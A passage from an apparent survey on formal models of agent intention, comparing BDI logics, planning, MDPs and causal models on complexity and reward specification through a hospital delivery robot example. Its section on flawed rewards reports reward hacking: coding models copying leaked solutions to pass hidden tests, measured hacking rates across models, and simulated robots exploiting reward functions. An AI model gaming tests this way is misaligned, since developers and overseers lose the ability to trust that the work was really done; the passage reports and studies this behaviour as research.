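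With a threshold θ of 0.5, the delivery robot's 0.9 chance of success is enough for it to intend the delivery, which it couldn't do in the decision-tree version of Rao and Georgeff's logic. But Ashton's assassin, with a 5% chance of a hit, can't intend the killing unless θ is below 0.05. Like the database theory, this theory separates beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from those that don't. The robot believes that a trip succeeds nine times out of ten. It also believes that the parcel will arrive, assuming it fulfils its intention.

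Side effects are still a problem. The theory treats two intentions as equivalent if, given the agent's beliefs, fulfilling either one means fulfilling the other. As long as the robot believes that it can't reach the ward without knocking over the bucket, intending to deliver is equivalent to intending to deliver and spill. The two intentions stop being equivalent only if the robot learns of a way round the bucket, much as in Cohen and Levesque's solution.

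The designer can make revision computable by listing progressively weaker versions of each intention, such as delivering the parcel today, then delivering it this week. When something changes, the agent falls back on the first version that is still coherent. The theory has no utilities, so it determines when the agent must weaken its intention but not whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

### An MDP as a causal model

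To represent an MDP as a causal influence model, one can make the choice of the whole policy π the single decision that Ward and colleagues' definition requires. Each time step then has variables for the state, the action and chance:

action(t) = π(state(t))

state(t + 1) = f(state(t), action(t), chance(t))

The utility is the sum of the rewards. Each action is now an effect of the policy, so the definition applies to outcomes at any step.

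Describing an agent only by its policy leaves out how the agent deliberates. A robot that reconsiders at every step and always reaches the same conclusion has the same policy as one that never reconsiders.

The translation needs information that an MDP may not contain. If each state is only an entry in a numbered list, any plan that guarantees the final state guarantees both the delivery and the spill. To separate them, the modeller has to split the state into variables, as in the planning task.

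An MDP's transition probabilities also don't specify how chance events are related. Suppose a robot must send a blood sample by lift A or lift B, each of which works half the time. The sample's arrival adds 10 to the robot's reward, and using lift B subtracts 1. The robot uses lift A, for an expected reward of 5. To test whether it intends the sample to arrive by lift A, we let it use lift B while guaranteeing an arrival by lift A whenever lift A would have worked. If the lifts always fail together, using B gives an expected reward of 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot has no reason to switch, and the arrival by lift A doesn't count as intended. If they fail independently, the probability of at least one arrival is 0.75, so using B gives 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, and the arrival by lift A does count as intended. An MDP in which the robot uses only one lift has the same transition probabilities in both cases.

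## How much computation does each formalism need?

How much computation a model needs depends on the task. The delivery robot has to choose an action, its designer may want to check a specification such as "stop if the ward cancels", and an investigator may want to decide whether the robot intended the spill. The same formalism can make one of these tasks easy and another very hard.

The computation needed also depends on how the model describes the world. The four two-valued variables in the planning version of the delivery give 16 states. Twenty such variables give 1,048,576 states, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. An algorithm whose running time grows only modestly with the number of states can therefore still be far too slow for a model that takes just fifty variables to describe.

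### Finding a plan

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The shortest plan can be exponentially long, but an algorithm can determine whether one exists without storing the whole plan. To check whether a plan of at most 16 steps leads from one state to another, the algorithm tries each state in turn as a halfway point. It checks whether one plan of at most 8 steps leads to that point and another leads from there to the end, and it checks for each of these shorter plans in the same way. It stores only one halfway point at a time for each level of splitting, which makes four for a plan of 16 steps. This saves memory but takes much more time, because the algorithm repeats many of the same checks.

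Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning each step of a computer with limited memory into an action, so that finding a plan amounts to predicting what the computer will do. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) continue this work for actions with one precondition and one effect, a case that Bylander had found to be NP-hard.

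Planning gets easier if no action undoes anything. In the delivery example, the actions can only add four facts: the door is open, the robot is in the ward, the bucket is on its side, and the parcel is delivered. Each step of a plan without wasted steps adds at least one new fact, so the plan has at most four steps. Because plans need no more steps than there are facts to add, an algorithm can check a proposed plan quickly by running it, which puts the problem in NP.

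If, in addition, no action requires a fact to be false, planning takes only polynomial time. The planner performs every action it can until nothing changes, then checks whether the goal holds. The delivery task fits this description once we drop a few unnecessary preconditions, such as requiring the door to be closed before the robot opens it. Finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-complete for such tasks, because one action can serve several later ones and it is hard to pick the best combination.

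Bylander called these worst-case results "not encouraging" for general-purpose planners, but planners have since made good use of the easy cases. Many solve a simplified task in which no action undoes anything, then use the length of that solution to estimate the distance to the goal in the real task.

Checking a finished plan is easier than finding one, because a program only has to run the plan to see whether it reaches the goal. But Lindner and colleagues proved that checking whether the plan uses a harm as a means can take much longer.

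### MDPs as linear programs

In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that solving an MDP is P-complete if the model lists every state. So a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but dividing the work among many processors probably won't speed it up dramatically.

One such algorithm treats the MDP as a linear program, the problem of making a sum as small or as large as possible while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. The program has one unknown for each state, its value, and one inequality for each action available there. The inequality requires the state to be worth at least as much as the action would bring. For the delivery robot, the task is to minimize V(closed) + V(open) subject to

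V(open) ≥ 8

V(closed) ≥ −0.5 + V(open)

V(open) ≥ 0 and V(closed) ≥ 0.

The solution is V(open) = 8 and V(closed) = 7.5, the values that value iteration found earlier.

Value iteration, unlike linear programming, can become very slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Simari and Parsons cite a bound on its running time that grows with 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and a million when γ is 0.999999, even though the second value has only five more digits. An agent that gives heavy weight to distant rewards can therefore need a very large number of passes.

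Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in the late 1970s. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that they were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. Every MDP with listed states can be written as a linear program, so the algorithm solves these too, in a number of operations that doesn't depend on how many digits their rewards, probabilities and discount factors have.

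The advance is smaller for MDPs than for linear programming in general, because Yinyu Ye had already proved in 2011 that two older methods are strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount factor. The new algorithm also covers discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

OpenAI's other result on linear programming makes no difference to MDPs. It refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by showing that the corners of a geometric shape can be too many edges apart for the textbook simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, to always finish in polynomial time. In the usual dual form of an MDP's linear program, each corner is a policy. Changing the action in one state at a time turns any policy into any other, so the number of edges between two corners is never more than the number of states.

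*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a result that does extend what we can solve, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games of chance in which both players can see the whole state. Such a game is like an MDP in which an opponent chooses the action in some of the states. The delivery example would become such a game if an opponent could shut the door.

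### Why the number of states still matters

None of these algorithms reduces the number of states. An MDP with 50 two-valued variables has a linear program with about 10¹⁵ unknowns, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of unknowns would take at least that many steps to write down their values. Special structure sometimes lets a program treat many states as one, but no method can rely on this. In the 1990s Michael Littman and colleagues proved that solving MDPs described by variables is EXPTIME-complete. Since EXPTIME is larger than P, no algorithm, including any future linear programming method, can solve all of them in time polynomial in the size of that description.

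Planning takes more computation if the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose the robot has a faulty door sensor with two possible readings. After ten readings it could have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and its best action may be different for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete even if the model lists every state. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough policy exists. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate the best value to any desired accuracy.

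With Cano Córdoba and colleagues' measure of intention, deciding whether an outcome was intended takes about as much computation as solving the MDP, once somebody has listed the states. To find P_max, for example, an algorithm can give a reward of 1 for reaching the outcome and 0 for everything else, then find the best policy. This is why a model checker could handle the 120,000 states of the pedestrian study in minutes. A model of a busy street with 50 two-valued variables would be far too large for it unless somebody simplified the model first.

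### Checking commitments

A BDI program usually chooses its next action quickly because a programmer has done the planning in advance. If its library has 200 plans with five conditions each, the interpreter makes at most 1,000 comparisons before it picks a plan that applies. If the program has to call a classical planner, the planner has to solve the problem that Bylander analysed.

A designer might use one of the logics to check that a list of requirements is consistent, but the logics don't choose actions. Suppose a robot must keep its intention to deliver until it believes it has delivered, and must also drop that intention as soon as the ward cancels. No robot can meet both requirements if the ward can cancel partway through a delivery.

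In 1998 Rao and Georgeff gave procedures that decide whether some model satisfies a given formula of their propositional BDI logics. They found that adding beliefs, desires and intentions makes this no harder than it is for the underlying logic of time. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, a common branching-time logic that can express "inevitably" and "until", and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for the richer CTL*. Cohen and Levesque's logic also has quantifiers such as "for every object", and no algorithm can decide every case for a logic that includes ordinary quantified logic.

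Checking whether a formula is true in one particular model is much easier than finding out whether the formula has any model. Rao and Georgeff showed in 1993 that checking takes linear time for one of their logics and polynomial time for another. A program can use the same method to decide whether the robot intends the spill in a given model, since "the robot intends the spill" is a formula. But the time grows with the size of the model, which has to list every state of every world. With 20 binary variables, a single world can have over a million states.

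### Finding the reasons for an action

Under the causal definitions, checking whether an agent intended an outcome requires searching through sets of outcomes for a minimal set that contains it, which means ruling out every smaller set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that checking whether the agent intended the action itself takes only polynomial time, because it only requires comparing the action's expected utility with that of the alternatives.

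Problems of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* passes some quick test?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and co-NP and lies within PSPACE. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent, and the problem becomes polynomial if no set needs to contain more than a fixed number of them. With 20 outcome variables there are over a million possible sets, but only 1,350 with one, two or three members. A limit of three seems reasonable for most investigations.

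Their bound is polynomial in the number of settings, but that number is harder to control because it doubles with every independent yes-or-no chance event. Ten such events give 1,024 settings. The definition by Ward and colleagues also requires a minimal set of settings in which to guarantee an outcome, and 1,024 settings form 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, too many to try one by one. Testing each set means finding the best alternative policy under the guarantee, which can be as hard as choosing an action in the first place. The delivery example needs little work because it has only two settings and three choices.

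Actual causation, which Ward and colleagues prove is necessary for intentionally causing something, poses a similar problem. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. No single voter could have changed the result, but any eight of the winner's voters could have by switching sides. Under Halpern's current definition, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight is a cause.

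To confirm that a given group of voters is a cause, one has to show that changing its votes would change the result and that changing fewer of them would not. The first question is in NP and the second is in co-NP, and the combined problem is complete for a class called D₁ᵖ. Deciding whether one particular voter was part of a cause is harder, because one must first find the other seven voters in the group. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give this problem as Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is easy for the vote because the voters are interchangeable, but most causal models have no such symmetry.

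Small changes in the definition of a cause can affect these results. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) studied two earlier versions. Under the original one, checking whether something is a cause is NP-complete if all variables have two values and Σ₂ᵖ-complete otherwise. A slight correction, meant to handle a counterexample, moved the problem up to a harder class, D₂ᵖ. The 2015 definition is simpler and easier to compute with.

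The table gives the worst-case results for all three tasks.

| Formalism | Choosing an action | Checking a specification | Deciding whether something was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI | fast with a plan library | EXPTIME-complete for consistency in CTL; polynomial for a listed model | polynomial for a listed model |
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | polynomial for a given plan | NP-complete, if the question is whether the plan uses a harm as a means |
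| MDP, listed states | P-complete | polynomial | polynomial, by the intention quotient |
| MDP, described by variables | EXPTIME-complete | exponential if the checker lists the states | exponential if the checker lists the states |
| Causal model | as hard as the decision it represents | – | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, by conjecture |

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

A designer can't tell from worst-case results which agent will do better at an ordinary task. For years, the standard way to compare agents was to test them in Tileworld, the grid of appearing and disappearing holes that Schut and Wooldridge used.

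Parsons and Simari (2003), in *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making*, summarize experiments that David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published in 1991. Like Schut and Wooldridge later, Kinny and Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents and varied how fast the world changed. The bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. In a fast-changing world the cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones.

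This supports Bratman's view that the right amount of stability depends on the circumstances. Schut and Wooldridge later found that slow planning hurt the cautious agent most, which suggests that caution works well only if it also takes little computation. But all these experiments compared BDI agents with each other, so they don't show how far the best of those agents fell short of the best possible agent.

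Simari and Parsons set out to measure this in 2004 by solving Tileworld as an MDP. In their version, the agent can move in any of eight directions and always knows where all the holes are. On an *n*-by-*n* grid, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not have a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states.

| Grid | States |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4,608 |
| 4×4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5×5 | 838,860,800 |
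| 6×6 | 2,473,901,162,496 |
| 7×7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 20×20 | about 10¹²³ |

By one estimate, a Markov decision process can be solved exactly only for grids up to 4×4 or perhaps 5×5. A BDI agent has no such limit, because it plans a route to one hole in the grid at a time and its planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the grid.

For larger grids, they simplified the MDP in two ways. The first limited the agent's knowledge to the closest one, two or three holes. On a 7×7 grid, this leaves 2,401 states with one hole and about 960,000 with up to three. In some versions, the agent also knew how many other holes were near each of these, which surprisingly seemed to make it perform worse. The second used a "moving window" of four overlapping 4×4 grids, with the agent in the middle. Each small grid had its own exact policy, and the agent followed the one with the highest expected reward.

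They compared these agents with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each 20 times at every rate of change and measuring the share of holes it reached. On the 7×7 grid, the best MDP agent, which tracked three holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On the 20×20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when holes came and went slowly, and it never did worse. The gap narrowed when holes came and went very fast, because they often vanished before any agent could reach them.

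Simari and Parsons called the work preliminary and their approximations "somewhat crude". On the larger grid, the BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the MDP agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, or 49 in all. A model of the whole 20×20 grid that tracked only the closest hole would have had 20⁴ = 160,000 states, fewer than the model of the 4×4 grid that they could solve exactly. So the BDI agent may have done better because it could see further, and the experiment provides little evidence about the value of intentions.

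### Large state spaces since then

Simari and Parsons decided by hand which details their agents should ignore. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns this in training, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play 49 Atari games from screen images, and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, many more than the number of states in the 20×20 Tileworld, so the 2004 result is no longer a reason to prefer BDI agents for large problems.

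These successes are compatible with the complexity results because the networks aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. A strong policy can still be far from optimal. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by leading it into positions it misjudged. Human amateurs could beat the same opponents.

A trained network, like any agent that has computed its policy in advance, saves hardly any computation by sticking to an earlier decision. Doing so can still save computation for an agent that has to search for a plan while the world changes. The delivery robot would have to search like this if the door jammed in a way that neither its plan library nor its training covered.

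## How hard is it to specify the agent's goals or rewards?

Before the delivery robot can move, someone has to specify what it should do or want. How much they have to write depends on the formalism.

| Formalism | What the designer writes | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| BDI program | plans, each with a trigger, a context and steps | one plan for a closed door, one for a jammed door, one for a cancellation, and so on |
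| Classical planning | a goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action | one fact and three actions |
| MDP | a reward for every transition, and the transition probabilities unless the agent learns them | 10, −1 and −0.5, and a 0.9 chance of success |
| Causal model | a graph, an equation for each variable, probabilities for chance events, and utilities | five equations and a 0.9 chance of success |

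The MDP row understates how much has to be specified. A task with 16 states and three actions has 16 × 3 × 16 = 768 combinations of state, action and next state, and strictly speaking, each needs a number. In practice, the designer writes a rule that sets values for a delivery, a spill and the opening of the door, and gives 0 to everything else. That zero is easy to overlook, but it means that the robot gets no penalty for frightening a patient or scratching a wall.

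### Pricing a spill

If the penalty for the spill is *c*, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 − *c* − 0.5 = 8.5 − *c*, and staying is worth 0. The robot therefore goes if *c* is below 8.5 and stays if it is above.

Large errors can therefore go undetected. If a designer sets *c* to 1 when it should be 6, the robot will behave the same on this route. But on a route where it could steer round the bucket for a penalty of 3, it should steer round and won't. On a route where deliveries succeed only one time in five, the trip is worth 1.5 − *c*, so the robot should stay at home but will go.

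*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with particular situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others. A robot built on this principle would conclude from the 1 only that the penalty for the spill should be less than 8.5, and would be careful with buckets in a new ward.

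*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a single reward, such as 7, has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function produces. Doubling every reward in the delivery example does not change the robot's preferences. Subtracting 8 from the reward for every step does change them, because staying takes one step and the trip takes two. Staying is then worth −8 and the trip 7.5 − 16 = −8.5, so the robot stays.

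### Bonuses that leave the task alone

A robot that learns by trial and error may wander for a long time before its first delivery, so designers often add rewards for progress. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 3 for opening the door. If the ward has cancelled the delivery, the robot will now open the door anyway, for a net reward of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and then stay in the corridor.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

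Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*

F(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains potential when it makes progress and loses it when it goes back. Over a whole run the added terms cancel except for −Φ(start), which is the same whatever the agent does. (Without discounting, this requires the final state to have a potential of 0.) The new reward therefore has the same best policies as the old one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

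If the open-door state has a potential of 3 and the others have 0, opening the door earns −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 and going through earns 8 − 3 = 5, for the same total of 7.5. After a cancellation, opening the door and then staying earns 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the robot doesn't open the door.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know something about the environment to use one safely. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, adding a potential is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. A well-chosen potential gives the agent good initial estimates, but it doesn't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with.

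### A task that no reward can express

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to use the north corridor on one of its two daily rounds and the south corridor on the other, in either order, so that each floor has time to dry. The MDP has two states, morning and evening, and two actions in each. The rewards for north and south are *n*₁ and *s*₁ in the morning, and *n*₂ and *s*₂ in the evening.

The two acceptable policies earn *n*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ + *n*₂. The two unacceptable ones earn *n*₁ + *n*₂ and *s*₁ + *s*₂. But

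(*n*₁ + *s*₂) + (*s*₁ + *n*₂) = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) + (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

If both acceptable policies are optimal, each earning *V*, then the two unacceptable ones earn 2*V* between them. Neither can earn more than *V*, so each earns exactly *V* and is also optimal. No choice of the four numbers therefore makes the acceptable policies the only optimal ones. Discounting the evening's rewards doesn't help, because the totals for the two pairs of policies still contain the same terms.

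The example is adapted from Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on what happened earlier. They consider three kinds of task, which a designer might define as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. Each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where any direction will do. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed.

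They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that solves a linear program to find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment, and a task expressible in each of two buildings may have no single reward that works in both.

If the hospital picks one order, such as "north in the morning, south in the evening", a reward for it is easy to write. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any one fixed policy of this kind, some reward can single it out. But they argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training actually produces, which is a much stronger requirement.

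### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This is the *reward hypothesis*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for it to hold. They take preferences to be between probability distributions over histories, and let the discount factor vary from step to step. A Markov reward then represents the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

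- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

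The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. The corridor task violates the fifth, which allows a shared first step to shrink or remove a preference but not to reverse it. The hospital prefers south in the evening after a morning in the north corridor, and north after a morning in the south corridor.

Limits on spills violate independence. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible but will tolerate at most one spill for every two requests, on average. Always going breaks the limit, so the hospital prefers always staying. If each option is mixed equally with staying, the preference reverses, because going half the time keeps within the limit and delivers something, while the other mix is still always staying. No fixed penalty per spill can reproduce this. With a penalty below 8.5 the robot always goes, above 8.5 it never goes, and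 at exactly 8.5 going and staying are equally good.

Completeness is also open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting the idea that some goals are incomparable. A hospital that can't say how many late parcels are as bad as one injured nurse doesn't have the preferences the theorem requires.

Skalse and Abate find similar limits by studying particular kinds of tasks. If an agent has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out ranking policies by safety and using speed only to break ties, except in degenerate cases. It also rules out judging a policy by the objective on which it performs worst.

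Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second reward function can adjust the first function's totals for this kind of caution across all possible histories. They allow an exception for environments where each state can be reached in only one way. The delivery task is nearly like that, and a designer could penalise failed trips more. But a robot that makes fifty trips a day would need a running total in its state.

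Their last class is the most interesting for comparing formalisms. "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the robot could do, but a reward can depend only on what it does. In any one known building, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise entering them, but no single reward does this for every building. Rao and Georgeff's logic can state the requirement in one line because it has an operator for what is optional, though stating it doesn't tell the robot how to comply.

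### Temporal formulas and reward machines

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets a designer write goals about whole histories without choosing numbers. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). "F delivered" requires the delivery to happen eventually, and "G upright" requires the bucket to stay upright throughout. The agent maximises the probability that its history makes the formula true.

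In the delivery example, the goal "F delivered" gives the trip a score of 0.9, so the robot makes the trip. Adding "and G upright" gives every policy a score of 0, since no delivery is possible without a spill, and the robot has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The designer no longer has to assign a numerical penalty to the spill, but also loses the option to do so, and must either ignore the spill or forbid it.

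Learning to achieve a specified goal can also be difficult. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe two environments that differ only in which of two actions is the good one. The good action reaches the goal with probability *p* per step, the bad one leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. After *N* steps, the probability that the agent has seen anything informative is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is under 10% for *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 100. However long the agent practises, *p* could be so small that the agent would probably still have to guess which action is good, even though repeating the good action is certain to reach the goal eventually.

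They prove that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in an unknown environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. This condition holds for "deliver within 30 steps" but not for "deliver eventually". Adding a deadline to a delivery seems acceptable in a hospital. A time limit would be harder to accept for "never enter the operating theatre", because the ban would have to expire at some point.

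People also misread the formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested learners and researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics, and found similar misconceptions in both groups. *STL* (2023) reanalysed the data and found signs that people had particular trouble recognising histories that violate a formula, which are the cases a designer most needs to catch.

A *reward machine* adds memory to a numerical reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues define it in *Reward Machines* (2020) as a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state. In their running example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in one state until the robot has the coffee, then moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration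 ends the task with no reward.

The corridor task needs three such states: no round yet, north used, and south used. Taking the other corridor in the evening earns 1 and taking the same one earns 0, so only the two acceptable orders earn 1. The machine therefore expresses the task that the four numbers could not express. The reward is Markov again once the agent's state includes the machine's state.

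The memory makes the MDP larger, because each environment state may now occur with each machine state. The memory is also finite, so although a machine can enforce "at most five spills a day" with a state for each number of spills, it can't count without a limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) proposes a richer language that can.

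The designer must also supply a *labelling function*, which turns raw experience into events such as "has the coffee". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If the robot's sensors can't tell the corridors apart, the reward machine for the drying floors is useless. Designers don't always have to write the reward machine by hand. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers have derived reward machines from other formal languages and from ordinary English.

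### What trained systems do with a flawed reward

Even when a goal can in principle be expressed as a reward, the reward function someone writes for it can be wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Language models can now write reward functions, train an agent on them and revise them based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots and finds that the benchmarks' own reference rewards are exploitable too. On humanoid tasks such as walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters, who were two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. To show that training alone didn't cause this, the researchers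 wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

Similar problems occur with language models that write software. Developers often train them on real programming problems and reward them when a hidden set of tests passes. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models earned this reward by copying solutions left in the environment, so the researchers had to remove those solutions and protect the tests.

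The frequency of such shortcuts varies widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models with access to tools and found rates of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can evidently do well without exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) highlights DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6%. That suggests the training taught R1-Zero to look for exploits, but it is one comparison within one family of models, and the survey warns against pooling rates from different tests.

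Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave more recent coding models 20 hard tasks, with three runs each, in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but the study did not examine their training.

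These results bear on intention because a reward function can differ from what the designer wanted, and the trained system can pursue something other than what the function rewards. A model that copies a solution to pass the tests shows the first problem. Its reward function describes its apparent aim quite well, and an investigator would be wrong to assume it was aiming for a proper repair. The CoinRun agents show the second, since they were rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. Gui's models may show both, if they learned to search because searching was once rewarded and kept searching where it couldn't be.

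A reward function can also be misread. Suppose the robot gets its 10 when a scale on the ward's shelf registers a weight, and the programmer has called this variable "delivered". A reader might infer from the name that the robot is aiming at a delivery, but a bag of laundry on the shelf would earn the same reward. Potentials can also mislead the reader. In the version with a potential of 3, opening the door earns 2.5, so the open door looks like an end in itself, but it is still only a means, and the robot's best policy is unchanged. An investigator should therefore treat the reward as a hypothesis about the robot's aims and test it by changing the situation.

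### Written plans and learned preferences

Hand-written goals and plans have gaps too. Suppose the door can be open, closed or jammed, the lift can be working or broken, and the parcel can be ordinary or chilled. There are then 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations. If the programmer makes each problem a separate subgoal, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 plans may be enough, but the problems interact. For example, a robot with a chilled parcel can't wait for someone to repair the lift. Each interaction needs its own plan, and the programmer is unlikely to think of them all.

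A gap in a plan library has milder effects than a gap in a reward. A robot with no plan for a jammed door gets stuck, or carries on with a plan that no longer makes sense, but it doesn't invent a new way of getting through. A classical planner does invent new plans, so if the goal is only "parcel = delivered", it may find a route through the operating theatre, which meets the goal as well as any other route. The risk therefore comes more from letting a program search through all the behaviour that the specification allows than from using numerical rewards.

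Classical planning and causal models can also omit an effect. If the modeller forgets the bucket, the robot will still knock it over, but neither the deletion test nor the causal definition can classify the spill, because the model has no variable for it.

Learning from human preferences spares the designer from writing the reward at all. People watch pairs of clips and choose the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward that explains their choices. (Inferring a reward from somebody's behaviour is a related method.) A common model assumes that people choose clip A over clip B with probability

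1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is a clip's total reward. Suppose 99% of people prefer a clean delivery to one with a spill, and 99% prefer a delivery with a spill to no delivery. Both differences then come out as ln 99, or about 4.6. In the original example the first difference was 1 and the second was 8.5. The model has mistaken how widely people agree for how much they care.

People can also judge only what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. On the care tasks, their completion ratings correlated at only 0.36 with the benchmark's scores, probably because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward matches someone's preferences,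 but warns that it may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that when people give rewards directly, they respond to the agent's whole policy and not just its latest step.

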